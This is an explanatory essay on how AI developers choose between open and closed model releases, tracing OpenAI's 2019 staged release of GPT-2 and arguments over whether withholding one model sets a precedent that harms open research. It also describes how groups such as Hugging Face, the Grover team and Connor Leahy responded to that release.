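# Open and closed release of AI models: does one company's choice set a precedent that harms the research community?

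## How AI models are released and why GPT-2 started the dispute

After training an AI model, a developer has to decide which parts of the work to share with outsiders, and on what terms. Some developers publish everything. Others let people use the model only through a website, or don't tell anyone that it exists. The choice affects who can study the model and who can misuse it. Since 2019 people have also argued about how one developer's choice influences other developers. According to this precedent argument, withholding one model may do little harm by itself, but it helps make withholding normal, which later harms open research. Critics of open release can use the same reasoning against a company that publishes a model they think it should have withheld.

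The dispute began in February 2019, when OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, announced a text-generating model called GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version.

### What a developer can release

The most important part of a model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it. A release can also include much more. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts the pieces into access to the model itself, material for judging its risks (documentation, test results, information about the training data) and material for replicating it (a technical paper, training code, the settings of the training run). These categories overlap, because nobody can rebuild the same model without the original training data, even with all the code.

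Solaiman then arranges releases in six levels. At the most closed level, only the developer's staff can examine the model, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen, though the public knew about both. In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first and larger ones later, while watching for misuse. With hosted access, the developer runs the model on its own servers, and people type in prompts and read the outputs. An API, an interface for other people's programs, gives researchers more access and sometimes lets them fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data. At the fifth level, people can download the model's weights. At the most open level, the developer publishes every component, including the training data, as the volunteer collective EleutherAI did with GPT-J.

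Staged release doesn't quite fit this scale because it is more a timetable than a kind of access. GPT-2 began as a staged release and ended up downloadable.

Offering a model through an API differs greatly from letting people download it. A company that hosts its model can see what people do with it, cut off abusers, or withdraw it. This control is the appeal of structured access, which lets outsiders use or study a model through a controlled interface without giving them the weights. The developer loses this control once the weights are out, which can happen earlier than planned. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted period.

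An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also releases the data and code. Developers often call these models open source, but the Open Source Initiative's formal definition of open-source AI requires more. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. If the developer cannot share some of the data, it only has to describe it.

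People dispute that last allowance. Schneier on Security's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) objects that training data does for a neural network what source code does for ordinary software, so a definition that lets developers withhold the data makes no sense. Many models don't meet even the looser standard. Anyone may download the two models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) under a permissive licence, but the announcement's one-sentence description of the training data (mostly English text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge) is not enough to rebuild them.

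A download is also only useful to someone who can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that it takes at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips just to load a reduced-precision version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Those chips cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, not including servers. This matters for any claim that withholding weights shuts out academics, since some could not have run the model anyway. Hardware cost was not much of an issue for GPT-2, which is about 270 times smaller than the Llama model.

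### Sharing before 2019

Machine learning was not always an open field. Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007) complained in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* that researchers had developed many powerful algorithms but were not sharing the software. By the late 2010s sharing had become more common, especially in language research. Google published its language model BERT in November 2018, and other researchers quickly built on it. Devlin and Chang (2018) presented the model in *Open Sourcing BERT* as a way round the shortage of training data for specialised language tasks. OpenAI had also raised expectations of openness. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and promised to share any patents with the world.

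However, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) shows that fewer than half of the papers at NeurIPS 2018, one of the field's two leading conferences, came with code. A year later the organisers told authors that they expected code but did not require it, and the share rose to 74.4%. Code sharing therefore increased in the year of the GPT-2 dispute, but this is weak evidence about precedent, because releasing the code for a typical paper gives away far less than releasing a state-of-the-art model.

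Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They asked each respondent how openly researchers should share three items from a list of seven. 84% said that researchers must share a high-level description of the methods every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model, the lowest figure for any item. Most respondents (59%) also agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethics of publishing before they publish.

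Taken at face value, this means that OpenAI withheld what researchers felt least obliged to share. But Zhang and colleagues ran the survey in September and October 2019, after seven months of argument about GPT-2, so the dispute may have influenced some of the answers. Only 17% of the people they contacted replied. And a researcher who won't say "every time" may still think that sharing should be the default, which is roughly where the average answer on trained models fell.

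### What OpenAI did with GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, which the company found by following links that Reddit users had rated well. GPT-2 could continue a given opening for a page or more. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

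OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. It said it was worried that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and it listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam and phishing.

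OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped to give the field time to discuss the implications. OpenAI was also open about wanting to set some kind of precedent. It offered the decision as a case study for later releases and quoted its charter, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing in future.

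In February, OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It moved to a staged release in May, when it published a second version and began sharing the larger ones privately with partners in AI and security research.

| 2019 | Largest version public | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
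| May | 355 million | Samples of output from all four sizes, part of the training text, a first analysis of how to detect GPT-2's writing |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code and weights, a detector for GPT-2 text |

(OpenAI's earlier posts give the sizes of the same three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million.) Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the final release on 5 November. Other groups had by then published larger language models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete test case of a staged release.

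The partners' research gave the original worry some support. In a Cornell study that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and got synthetic propaganda for each. Detection was also hard. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated that a usable system might need 99.9% or better.

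In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for it and no actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat, and that a determined group could build such a model without waiting for a release. OpenAI also considered that making the model larger seemed to be adding less to the credibility of its text, which readers scored at 6.91 out of 10 for the full model and 6.72 for the version already public.

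The misuse finding is weaker evidence for either side than it may look. OpenAI had not yet released the full model during those nine months, so it was mostly observing what people did with the smaller versions. One would expect to see no harm if the fears were exaggerated, but also if the delay worked or if the people misusing the model kept quiet about it.

### The first reactions

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later wrote that machine-learning researchers and people in AI policy reacted differently to the decision in 2019. Many researchers thought it was a deliberate bid for media attention. Many also felt that it made the work harder to replicate and check, and so damaged academic norms of openness, which people follow partly because others do. People in AI policy largely approved because they were glad somebody had started on rules for publishing risky research,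 even if this model was not especially dangerous. CSET's account comes from the policy side and doesn't give the number of people who held each view, but its description of the researchers matches what others saw at the time.

One of them was Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the reaction among academic language researchers was largely negative. He estimated that another group would need $50,000 to $100,000 and at least a couple of months to train an equivalent model. He thought this delay would give people useful time to prepare. But the most dangerous users, such as a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, could easily pay for the training, while small organisations that might have worked on defences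 could not. Howard said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was firmer. It complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model while refusing academics, and had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of an assessment. It also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it, then publishes it. Fake news has no vendor who can fix it, and in February OpenAI had given no date for releasing the model. The move to staged release in May partly addressed this last complaint. It did not address EFF's larger fear that big private laboratories would now see withholding as acceptable, leading to fewer publications and something like an arms race between companies.

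By August some people were hoping that the staged release would set the precedent EFF feared. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the staged release had not been very useful for GPT-2, since the model was too easy to replicate, but that it might be useful because it "sets a precedent for future projects".

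Restricted release became more common after GPT-2, particularly for powerful models from large companies, according to a chart of models from 2018 to 2022 by Solaiman, who had co-written OpenAI's post on the final GPT-2 release. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. This order of events fits the precedent argument, but the chart covers only about a year of releases before GPT-2, and models were also becoming more capable and valuable at the same time. It is still unclear whether closing a model sets a precedent that harms the research community, or whether opening one can do so too.

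## The argument that one release decision changes everyone's

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, made the precedent argument shortly after the GPT-2 announcement. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay in an online magazine about AI, he wrote that OpenAI's record of publishing its work had inspired others to publish theirs. If the company reversed that policy, "other researchers may follow suit", and the field could lose the open culture behind much of its progress. Zhang spent only a few sentences on this, so it helps to write out the steps:

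1. An influential developer withholds a model.
2. Other developers take this as permission to withhold theirs, or even as a duty.
3. As more of them withhold, people stop expecting developers to share.
4. Research suffers, because outsiders can no longer build on the best models or check claims about them.
5. The loss to research is larger than whatever safety the original decision gained.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI was influential and withheld a model, but any of the argument's other steps could be false. Rival developers might ignore OpenAI, for instance, or a few might copy it without changing what everyone else expects.

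Zhang gave the most support to the claim that research would suffer. Researchers who can download existing work don't have to rebuild it before they improve on it. Open code reaches people who never read research blogs, such as the artists who used it to make a portrait that sold for nearly half a million dollars. It also lets others check surprising results. Zhang granted that nobody would doubt OpenAI's results, but argued that a less honest laboratory could claim anything if withholding the evidence became normal.

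He also thought that withholding GPT-2 did little for safety. In his view, society has to restrict physically destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could deceive people by having his enemies erased from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop did much less damage because everyone knows about it.

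Zhang offered little beyond OpenAI's influence to support the claim that others would follow. EFF explained more about how it could happen. Private laboratories already have commercial reasons to keep data and code to themselves, and an open research culture gives them a social reason to publish anyway. If a respected laboratory breaks with that culture and keeps its good reputation, the next laboratory has less to fear from doing the same.

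Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one. OpenAI's staged release came fairly close to this, but the company never set the final date in advance.

### The case for setting a precedent

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Like Zhang, he expected the decision to influence others, but he thought this was a good reason to withhold the model. He argued that if researchers waited until someone built a very dangerous model before discussing when to withhold one, they would have to invent the rules under pressure. He thought GPT-2 let them practise on a model that could do some harm, but not catastrophic harm. He also wanted to give lawmakers time, since he expected that some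 organisation would eventually do anything profitable and legal. To limit the effect on research, he suggested giving the model to non-profit institutions under contract for specific research projects.

Zelikman also had a good answer on Photoshop. Zhang had pointed out that GPT-2's text contradicted itself, as in a sample story where the unicorns have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. But Zelikman was mainly worried about floods of short comments that create a false appearance of public support, and these don't need a consistent plot. People who know that such comments exist still can't tell which ones are fake. If websites verified every user, people would lose their anonymity, and if people listened only to those they already trust, they would be pushed into echo chambers.

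The weak point in Zelikman's case is that he himself expected little protection. He thought a copy of GPT-2 would probably be online within a few months and, like Howard, that the users with the most to gain could build their own. His case therefore depends largely on the precedent and the conversation it started.

Zelikman and Zhang agreed more about precedent than their titles suggest. Both expected other developers to imitate the decision, and both accepted that some models should not be public immediately. They disagreed about whether withholding should have an end date. Zelikman thought a plain refusal would get more attention than a delay, and that promising to release the model once the laws improved would sound like a threat. But a refusal with no end date is the kind of precedent Zhang feared most. Most research can stay open if other developers copy a rule, such as withholding a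 model when there is specific evidence of danger, but not if they copy only the withholding.

### How a norm can tip

Neither Zhang nor Zelikman explained how one refusal could spread through a whole field. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had worked out a general answer forty years earlier, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He considered decisions where what each person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others have already made the same choice. His main example was a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person does.

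The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose ten laboratories all publish their models, and each will stop once a set number of others have stopped. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The laboratory with threshold 0 stops whatever the others do. This leads the laboratory with threshold 1 to stop, then the laboratory with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have stopped.

If the laboratory with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first laboratory would still close, but no others would follow, because each needs to see at least two closures and there would be only one. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6.

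*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition that a behaviour can spread to all N members of a group only if, for every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L members have a threshold of L or less. In the changed example, only one laboratory has a threshold of 1 or less, so the condition fails at L = 1.

This partly supports the precedent argument, because it shows that a single decision can change a whole field even if most of the field would have preferred to stay open. But predicting such a change requires knowing how the next laboratory in line would respond, as well as knowing that OpenAI is influential and that the field is drifting towards secrecy. Neither Zhang nor EFF had evidence about that laboratory. Granovetter also warned against inferring people's preferences from what the group did. A newspaper would probably describe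 his two versions of the crowd as a mob of radicals and a group of solid citizens with one troublemaker, although they differ only in one person's threshold.

People don't follow exact thresholds, so Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which members sometimes acted against theirs. In groups of 100, a little randomness carried the behaviour past the gaps and made the outcome much more predictable. In groups of ten it hardly helped. The share of members who joined still had a standard deviation across groups of about 21 percentage points, compared with 27 without randomness. Only a few companies train frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, so predicting their behaviour is probably more like predicting a group of ten.

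Granovetter's simple threshold example also leaves out the possibility that someone who has joined a riot goes home again. This matters for GPT-2 because OpenAI published the full model after nine months, so a developer deciding in 2020 could have copied either the initial refusal or the eventual release.

Developers may also copy each other for different reasons. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts the theories into two groups: firms follow others that seem to know more, or they imitate rivals to avoid falling behind. OpenAI had tested the full GPT-2 and most outsiders hadn't, so they might have treated its refusal to release the model as evidence of danger. A company might also stop publishing simply because a rival had stopped but could still use the company's research.

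But competition can also lead laboratories to make different release decisions. *Competition or Imitation?*, by Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, contrasts theories of imitation with a school of thought in which competition makes organisations diverge. On that view, when one laboratory stops releasing its models openly, another might see an opportunity in releasing its own.

### Closures that would have happened anyway

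Even if all ten laboratories stop releasing their models openly, one after another, that doesn't prove that any of them imitated another. If private models become more valuable every year, each laboratory might close its models once secrecy is profitable enough for it, regardless of what the others do. Because the laboratories have different costs, they would do this one at a time until all ten had closed their models. An outsider would see the same sequence of events as in the threshold example.

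The economist Charles Manski (2006) distinguished two explanations for why people in a group behave alike. Each person may become more likely to do something because others in the group do it (endogenous effects), or they may all face similar conditions (correlated effects). The behaviour can look the same in both cases, and Manski calls the difficulty of telling them apart the reflection problem.

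We can separate the two by asking what the other laboratories would have done if the first had stayed open. Precedent explains only the closures that would not have happened anyway. The table applies this test to the ten laboratories and to cases where imitation and commerce both played a part.

| Situation | Other labs that close if the first closes | Other labs that close if the first stays open |
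|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0, 1, 2 … 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Threshold of 1 changed to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| As above, but commercial value lowers the others' thresholds by 1 | 9 | 0 |
| As above, but commercial value lowers them by 2 | 9 | 9 |
| No imitation, each lab closes when secrecy pays | 9 | 9 |

When commercial value lowers the thresholds by 1, removing either the first laboratory's example or the commercial pressure would prevent all nine closures, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of them commerce caused. With slightly more commercial pressure, two of the other laboratories close even if no other laboratory has, and the first laboratory's decision no longer affects what the others do.

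The test also has to cover timing. If a laboratory would have closed in 2023 but closed in 2020 because of OpenAI, researchers lost three years of access because of the precedent. Zhang's argument could still hold, since three years is a long time in AI research, but the harm would be much smaller than the end of open source. How much of the actual secrecy after 2019 came from commercial motives is a separate and more difficult question.

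### Why advocates of caution also rely on precedent

People who want developers to withhold dangerous models need other developers to do the same at least as much as Zhang needed OpenAI to stay open, because withholding a model achieves little if another laboratory publishes an equivalent a month later. OpenAI had offered its own decision as a case study for the field. Howard was not sure he wanted to promote a norm that accepted the AI equivalent of zero-day attacks, which exploit a computer security flaw before defenders have had time to prepare. Connor Leahy, a student who decided against publishing his own copy of GPT-2, was also thinking about norms for more dangerous models.

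*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why restraint by most developers may not be enough. The paper considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some action without the others' consent, but each makes errors in judging whether the action is good. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one person wrongly thinks it is good, and the larger the group, the more likely this mistake becomes.

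Even if no developer is reckless or greedy, when each of N developers has an independent chance p of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 10%, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, for five developers and about 65% for ten.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations should be less willing to act alone. People can follow it by sharing their reasoning, allowing for the chance that they are the most optimistic member of the group, or deferring to a vote or an existing institution. The paper's examples include the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety.

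A precedent for caution would help by lowering each developer's chance of error. If OpenAI's example cut that chance from 10% to 5% for all five developers, the chance of at least one harmful release would fall from 41% to 23%. But if one developer is determined to publish, the other four can only delay the outcome.

The 41% also depends on the developers making independent mistakes. Developers who read the same papers and hire from the same universities tend to make the same mistakes, and if all five always reached the same verdict, the chance would fall back to 10%. The assumption of independence is also hard to reconcile with the precedent argument, which assumes that developers copy one another. And the calculation applies only to models that are too dangerous to release, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 was one of them.

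The same mathematics can support openness. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse has a mirror image when any one member of a group can block something that needs everyone, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. If open publishing survives only while every major laboratory takes part, the most anxious laboratory can end it for all of them. If five laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly withholding a model, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so and end the norm. EFF's complaint that OpenAI had acted unilaterally and its request that laboratories consult a wider group of researchers and policy experts before withholding anything both fit this version well. But openness is only this fragile if the laboratories' thresholds are like those in the first row of the table.

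It isn't clear what the principle of conformity would have recommended for GPT-2. In February 2019, academic language researchers would probably have voted for release, while people in AI policy might well have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should get a vote. They also acknowledge that some unilateral acts seem good in hindsight, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures.

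Three OpenAI researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), studied how competing companies could keep up this kind of restraint. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* treats responsible development as a collective action problem. Every company might prefer that they all take care, but each is tempted to save time by taking less care itself. Taking care includes being willing to delay a release until the developer has established that the system is safe.

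In their model, two companies each choose to cooperate, by developing responsibly, or to defect. Let p be the probability that a company gives to the other cooperating. It should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive when trust is higher, when mutual cooperation pays more, when cooperating alone costs less, when taking advantage of the other company pays less, and when mutual defection is worse.

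With hypothetical payoffs of a = 3, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 1, a company should cooperate when p is above one half. A company that thinks its rival has a 40% chance of cooperating will defect, but if it sees the rival delay a risky release and raises its estimate to 60%, it will cooperate. If c rises to 2.5 because being first to market has become more valuable, p has to be above two thirds, so an estimate of 60% is no longer enough. If c rises to 4, cooperation isn't worthwhile at any value of p. Setting a good example can therefore help only while the reward for exploiting it is fairly small.

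Askell and colleagues also describe virtuous and vicious cycles, in which one company's visible trust or distrust increases the other's. They admit that cooperation in practice comes in degrees, and that it may be unclear whether a company has broken an agreement. This is a serious problem for release decisions, because developers disagree about which choice counts as cooperating. If cooperating means publishing research for others to use, the same inequality applies to Zhang's fear. A laboratory that publishes while its rivals withhold gives away its work, and each refusal to publish makes it less confident that anyone will share in return.

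### A sound forecast or a slippery slope

Calling the precedent argument a slippery slope doesn't show that it is wrong. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which someone might like, materially raises the probability that other people will make decision B, which that person opposes. He argues that this happens often enough to take seriously, but that anyone who predicts it should identify how A would lead to B. Pointing to a sensible line between A and B doesn't fully answer such a prediction, because other people may not draw the line there.

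*Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that when lawyers say a decision would set a precedent, they usually mean that its justification would also support another decision. OpenAI's justification for withholding a large language model was that people could misuse it at scale. This applies at least as well to more capable models, so it was reasonable to forecast that OpenAI would withhold some of them too, and that other laboratories with the same worry would at least consider doing the same.

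The argument is missing a step between withholding a model for fear of misuse and general secrecy. That fear doesn't justify withholding a harmless model or hiding a method to keep an advantage over competitors.

OpenAI's decision may have changed people's opinions. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh suggests that people often infer from a rule's existence that the reasons for it are probably sound. But what they infer depends on what they think those reasons are. Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was looking for publicity, so they were unlikely to conclude that withholding models was good practice.

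More plausibly, OpenAI's decision made it easier for later companies to withhold their models. OpenAI took much of the criticism that comes with going first, and it gave those companies a respectable reason to cite. Its list of possible misuses did not specify how dangerous a model must be before a developer should withhold it. Even if OpenAI was sincere, a company with purely commercial motives could therefore give the same reason, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that the company had other motives.

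The claim that the loss exceeds the safety gain also needs more support. A critic should count only the later closures that OpenAI caused, and subtract any harm that those closures prevented. If other developers learned to withhold only dangerous models, some of the closures would be a benefit of the precedent. Neither Zhang nor EFF tried to estimate any of this, which is understandable in essays written so soon after the announcement. They identified a risk but did not show that it outweighed the safety gain.

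Zelikman expected that practising on GPT-2 would prepare researchers for more dangerous models, but it could have taught them to ignore warnings. OpenAI eventually published the full model after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and anyone who had thought the danger was exaggerated could take that as confirmation. Volokh notes that one decision can also make a later one less likely. Several other groups were building models like GPT-2 in 2019, and they had to decide what to release while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version.

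## Who copied OpenAI's delay in 2019 and who refused

In the year after OpenAI announced GPT-2, at least ten other groups trained models like it, some of them much larger, and had to decide what to publish. The most detailed account of what they did is Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. Between 2019 and 2021 he carried out 42 interviews with 37 people, including staff at OpenAI, several of the people who built their own versions of GPT-2, and other researchers at universities and companies. He also drew on papers, company blogs and thousands of tweets.

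Shevlane met some of his interviewees at conferences and found others by emailing authors in bulk, though the vast majority of those he emailed never replied. He thinks that those who did were probably more interested than most in AI risk or in publishing rules. Some interviewees seemed to treat him like a journalist and became defensive. He gives most of them pseudonyms in the dissertation, including two people from OpenAI whom he calls Cameron and Robin. These limits don't cast much doubt on who released what, which is mostly on the public record. They matter more for his account of why, because he could only ask the people who agreed to talk.

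| Date | Developer and model | Largest version (parameters) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Hugging Face, its own version of GPT-2 | Unknown | Withheld anything bigger than OpenAI had released |
| May 2019 | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI, Grover | Similar to the full GPT-2 | Withheld the largest version until September |
| June 2019 | Connor Leahy, copy of GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Announced a release, then withheld it |
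| June 2019 | Facebook and Harvard, model for research on detecting AI text | 1.4 billion | Withheld |
| July 2019 | AI21 Labs, HAIM | Unknown | Released only a 345-million version |
| August 2019 | Nvidia, Megatron | 8.3 billion | Withheld the weights, published the training code |
| August 2019 | Brown University students, OpenGPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Released |
| September 2019 | Salesforce, CTRL | 1.6 billion | Released |
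| January 2020 | Google, Meena | 2.6 billion | Withheld |
| February 2020 | Microsoft, Turing-NLG | 17 billion | Withheld |

### The first groups to hold back

OpenAI encouraged others to follow. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI explainability and reasoning should inform future AI models*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman talked of needing a "dry run" and a norm for not sharing. In early March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with other organisations, held a dinner to discuss the subject. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* how the guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company, deciding whether to publish an invented breakthrough, such as a system that finds software vulnerabilities automatically.

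Afterwards 20 researchers answered a short survey, which the organisers admitted was unscientific. Some thought openness was still best in almost all cases, some thought a review before publication might be useful, and some preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules. Nobody had written such rules, so a group that wanted to be careful had little to copy except OpenAI's release schedule.

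Shevlane heard that a guest who had recently designed the pre-publication review at a major corporate laboratory left the dinner keen to look into adding a check for malicious uses. It is unclear whether the laboratory ever added one.

Hugging Face, which was then developing a chatbot, was the first to copy the schedule openly. The company was a public supporter of open source, but in May it announced that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. Someone there told Shevlane that releasing it first would have been unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway.

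AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, did much the same in July. It released a version of its text generator no larger than the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover, though it said people were exaggerating the risk of fake news compared with the benefits of better writing, and it doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It followed OpenAI "for now" out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue.

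AI21 and Hugging Face are the best evidence that OpenAI's decision changed what others did. AI21 thought the danger was small, so it would presumably have published its larger model if OpenAI had published GPT-2. But the two companies copied only a pause, which Hugging Face expected to end soon, and neither promised to keep anything private after OpenAI had released its full model.

The Grover team copied OpenAI more reluctantly. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues built Grover to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. They had first asked OpenAI for access to GPT-2, but OpenAI offered only a demonstration of one of the mid-sized versions, without the weights or any way to change how the model selected words. The team decided they couldn't do their research on those terms, so they trained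 their own model in about two months.

Zellers told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers who couldn't study such models would be unable to respond when an adversary built a better one. He also thought Grover's detectors were a good enough defence for the time being. He held back the largest version because some other language researchers considered these models dangerous, and publishing immediately might "rub people the wrong way".

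The Grover team restricted its release only loosely. Anyone who wanted the largest version could email Zellers, who looked up the person's name on Google before sharing the model. The team also published Grover's training code, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-2. Although the team matched OpenAI's release schedule by model size, Grover was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news, so models of the same size did not carry the same risk.

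### Connor Leahy changes his mind

In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish his version unless someone could change his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and had never worked with this type of model before. He said the code OpenAI had released was "basically 80% of what you need".

Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed. The warnings also attracted him. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, and that he thought of himself as a hacker and found it much cooler to do something scary. He suspected that the same warnings put off more established researchers.

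Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his announcement. By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and some of the researchers who had made GPT-2. Clark told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had said in public, using examples such as Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy liked the people he spoke to and came away more worried about the harms, but he still intended to release the model.

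Then he talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris did not think releasing this model would do much damage. He worried that developers of much more powerful future systems might rush them out before making them safe. He saw the GPT-2 delay as an early attempt to make caution normal before anyone built such systems.

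Leahy reversed his position. He thought there was a small chance that people would later study GPT-2 as the case that set the field's norms, and he didn't want to be famous as the first person to go against those norms. He said the existing norm was "publish everything or we will make fun of you" and that he had been part of the problem.

His copy also turned out to be poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) compares it with the original on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and Leahy's model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He thought his model was probably no more dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still kept it private, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because releasing it would undermine his message.

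So Leahy withheld a weak model almost entirely for the sake of the precedent. This shows that the argument about precedent can persuade somebody, but it was a fairly easy test. By the time he explained his decision, he knew he wasn't giving up a working GPT-2, and the person who convinced him came from an institute he already admired. OpenAI's public case about the dangers of GPT-2 hadn't been enough to persuade him.

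Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, the collective that published GPT-J. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that delaying the release of language models does not solve the problem of people using them to spread falsehoods, and that keeping the technology away from selected people is infeasible. Someone can accept these arguments and still think that a developer who asks for more time should get it, but Leahy's reversal did not lead to a lasting habit of withholding models.

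### Google's free computing and the first public copy

Leahy could not have paid for his project himself. Google gave him computing that he valued at about $43,000, through a programme for researchers and start-ups. He had almost given up because the chips Google first lent him had too little memory. When Google's team asked for feedback, he said he was trying to recreate GPT-2 and would need a far bigger system, and they offered him one.

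He guessed that somebody at Google just wanted to see what would happen. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who got free computing from the same team, had a more convincing explanation. Developers have to adapt a large model's code to a particular kind of chip, and for a while it was much easier to train something like GPT-2 on Google's chips than on Nvidia's. Every paper about a model trained on Google's chips advertised them, and any company that wanted to build on the work would have to pay to use those chips. The Grover and Salesforce papers also thank Google's cloud staff.

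Nvidia had the same incentive. It kept Megatron's weights private but published the code for training the model on large numbers of Nvidia chips. Gokaslan thought a high-school student with this code and enough money could train a model like GPT-2. So both companies competing to sell the hardware were making it easier to get round OpenAI's delay, while withholding large models of their own.

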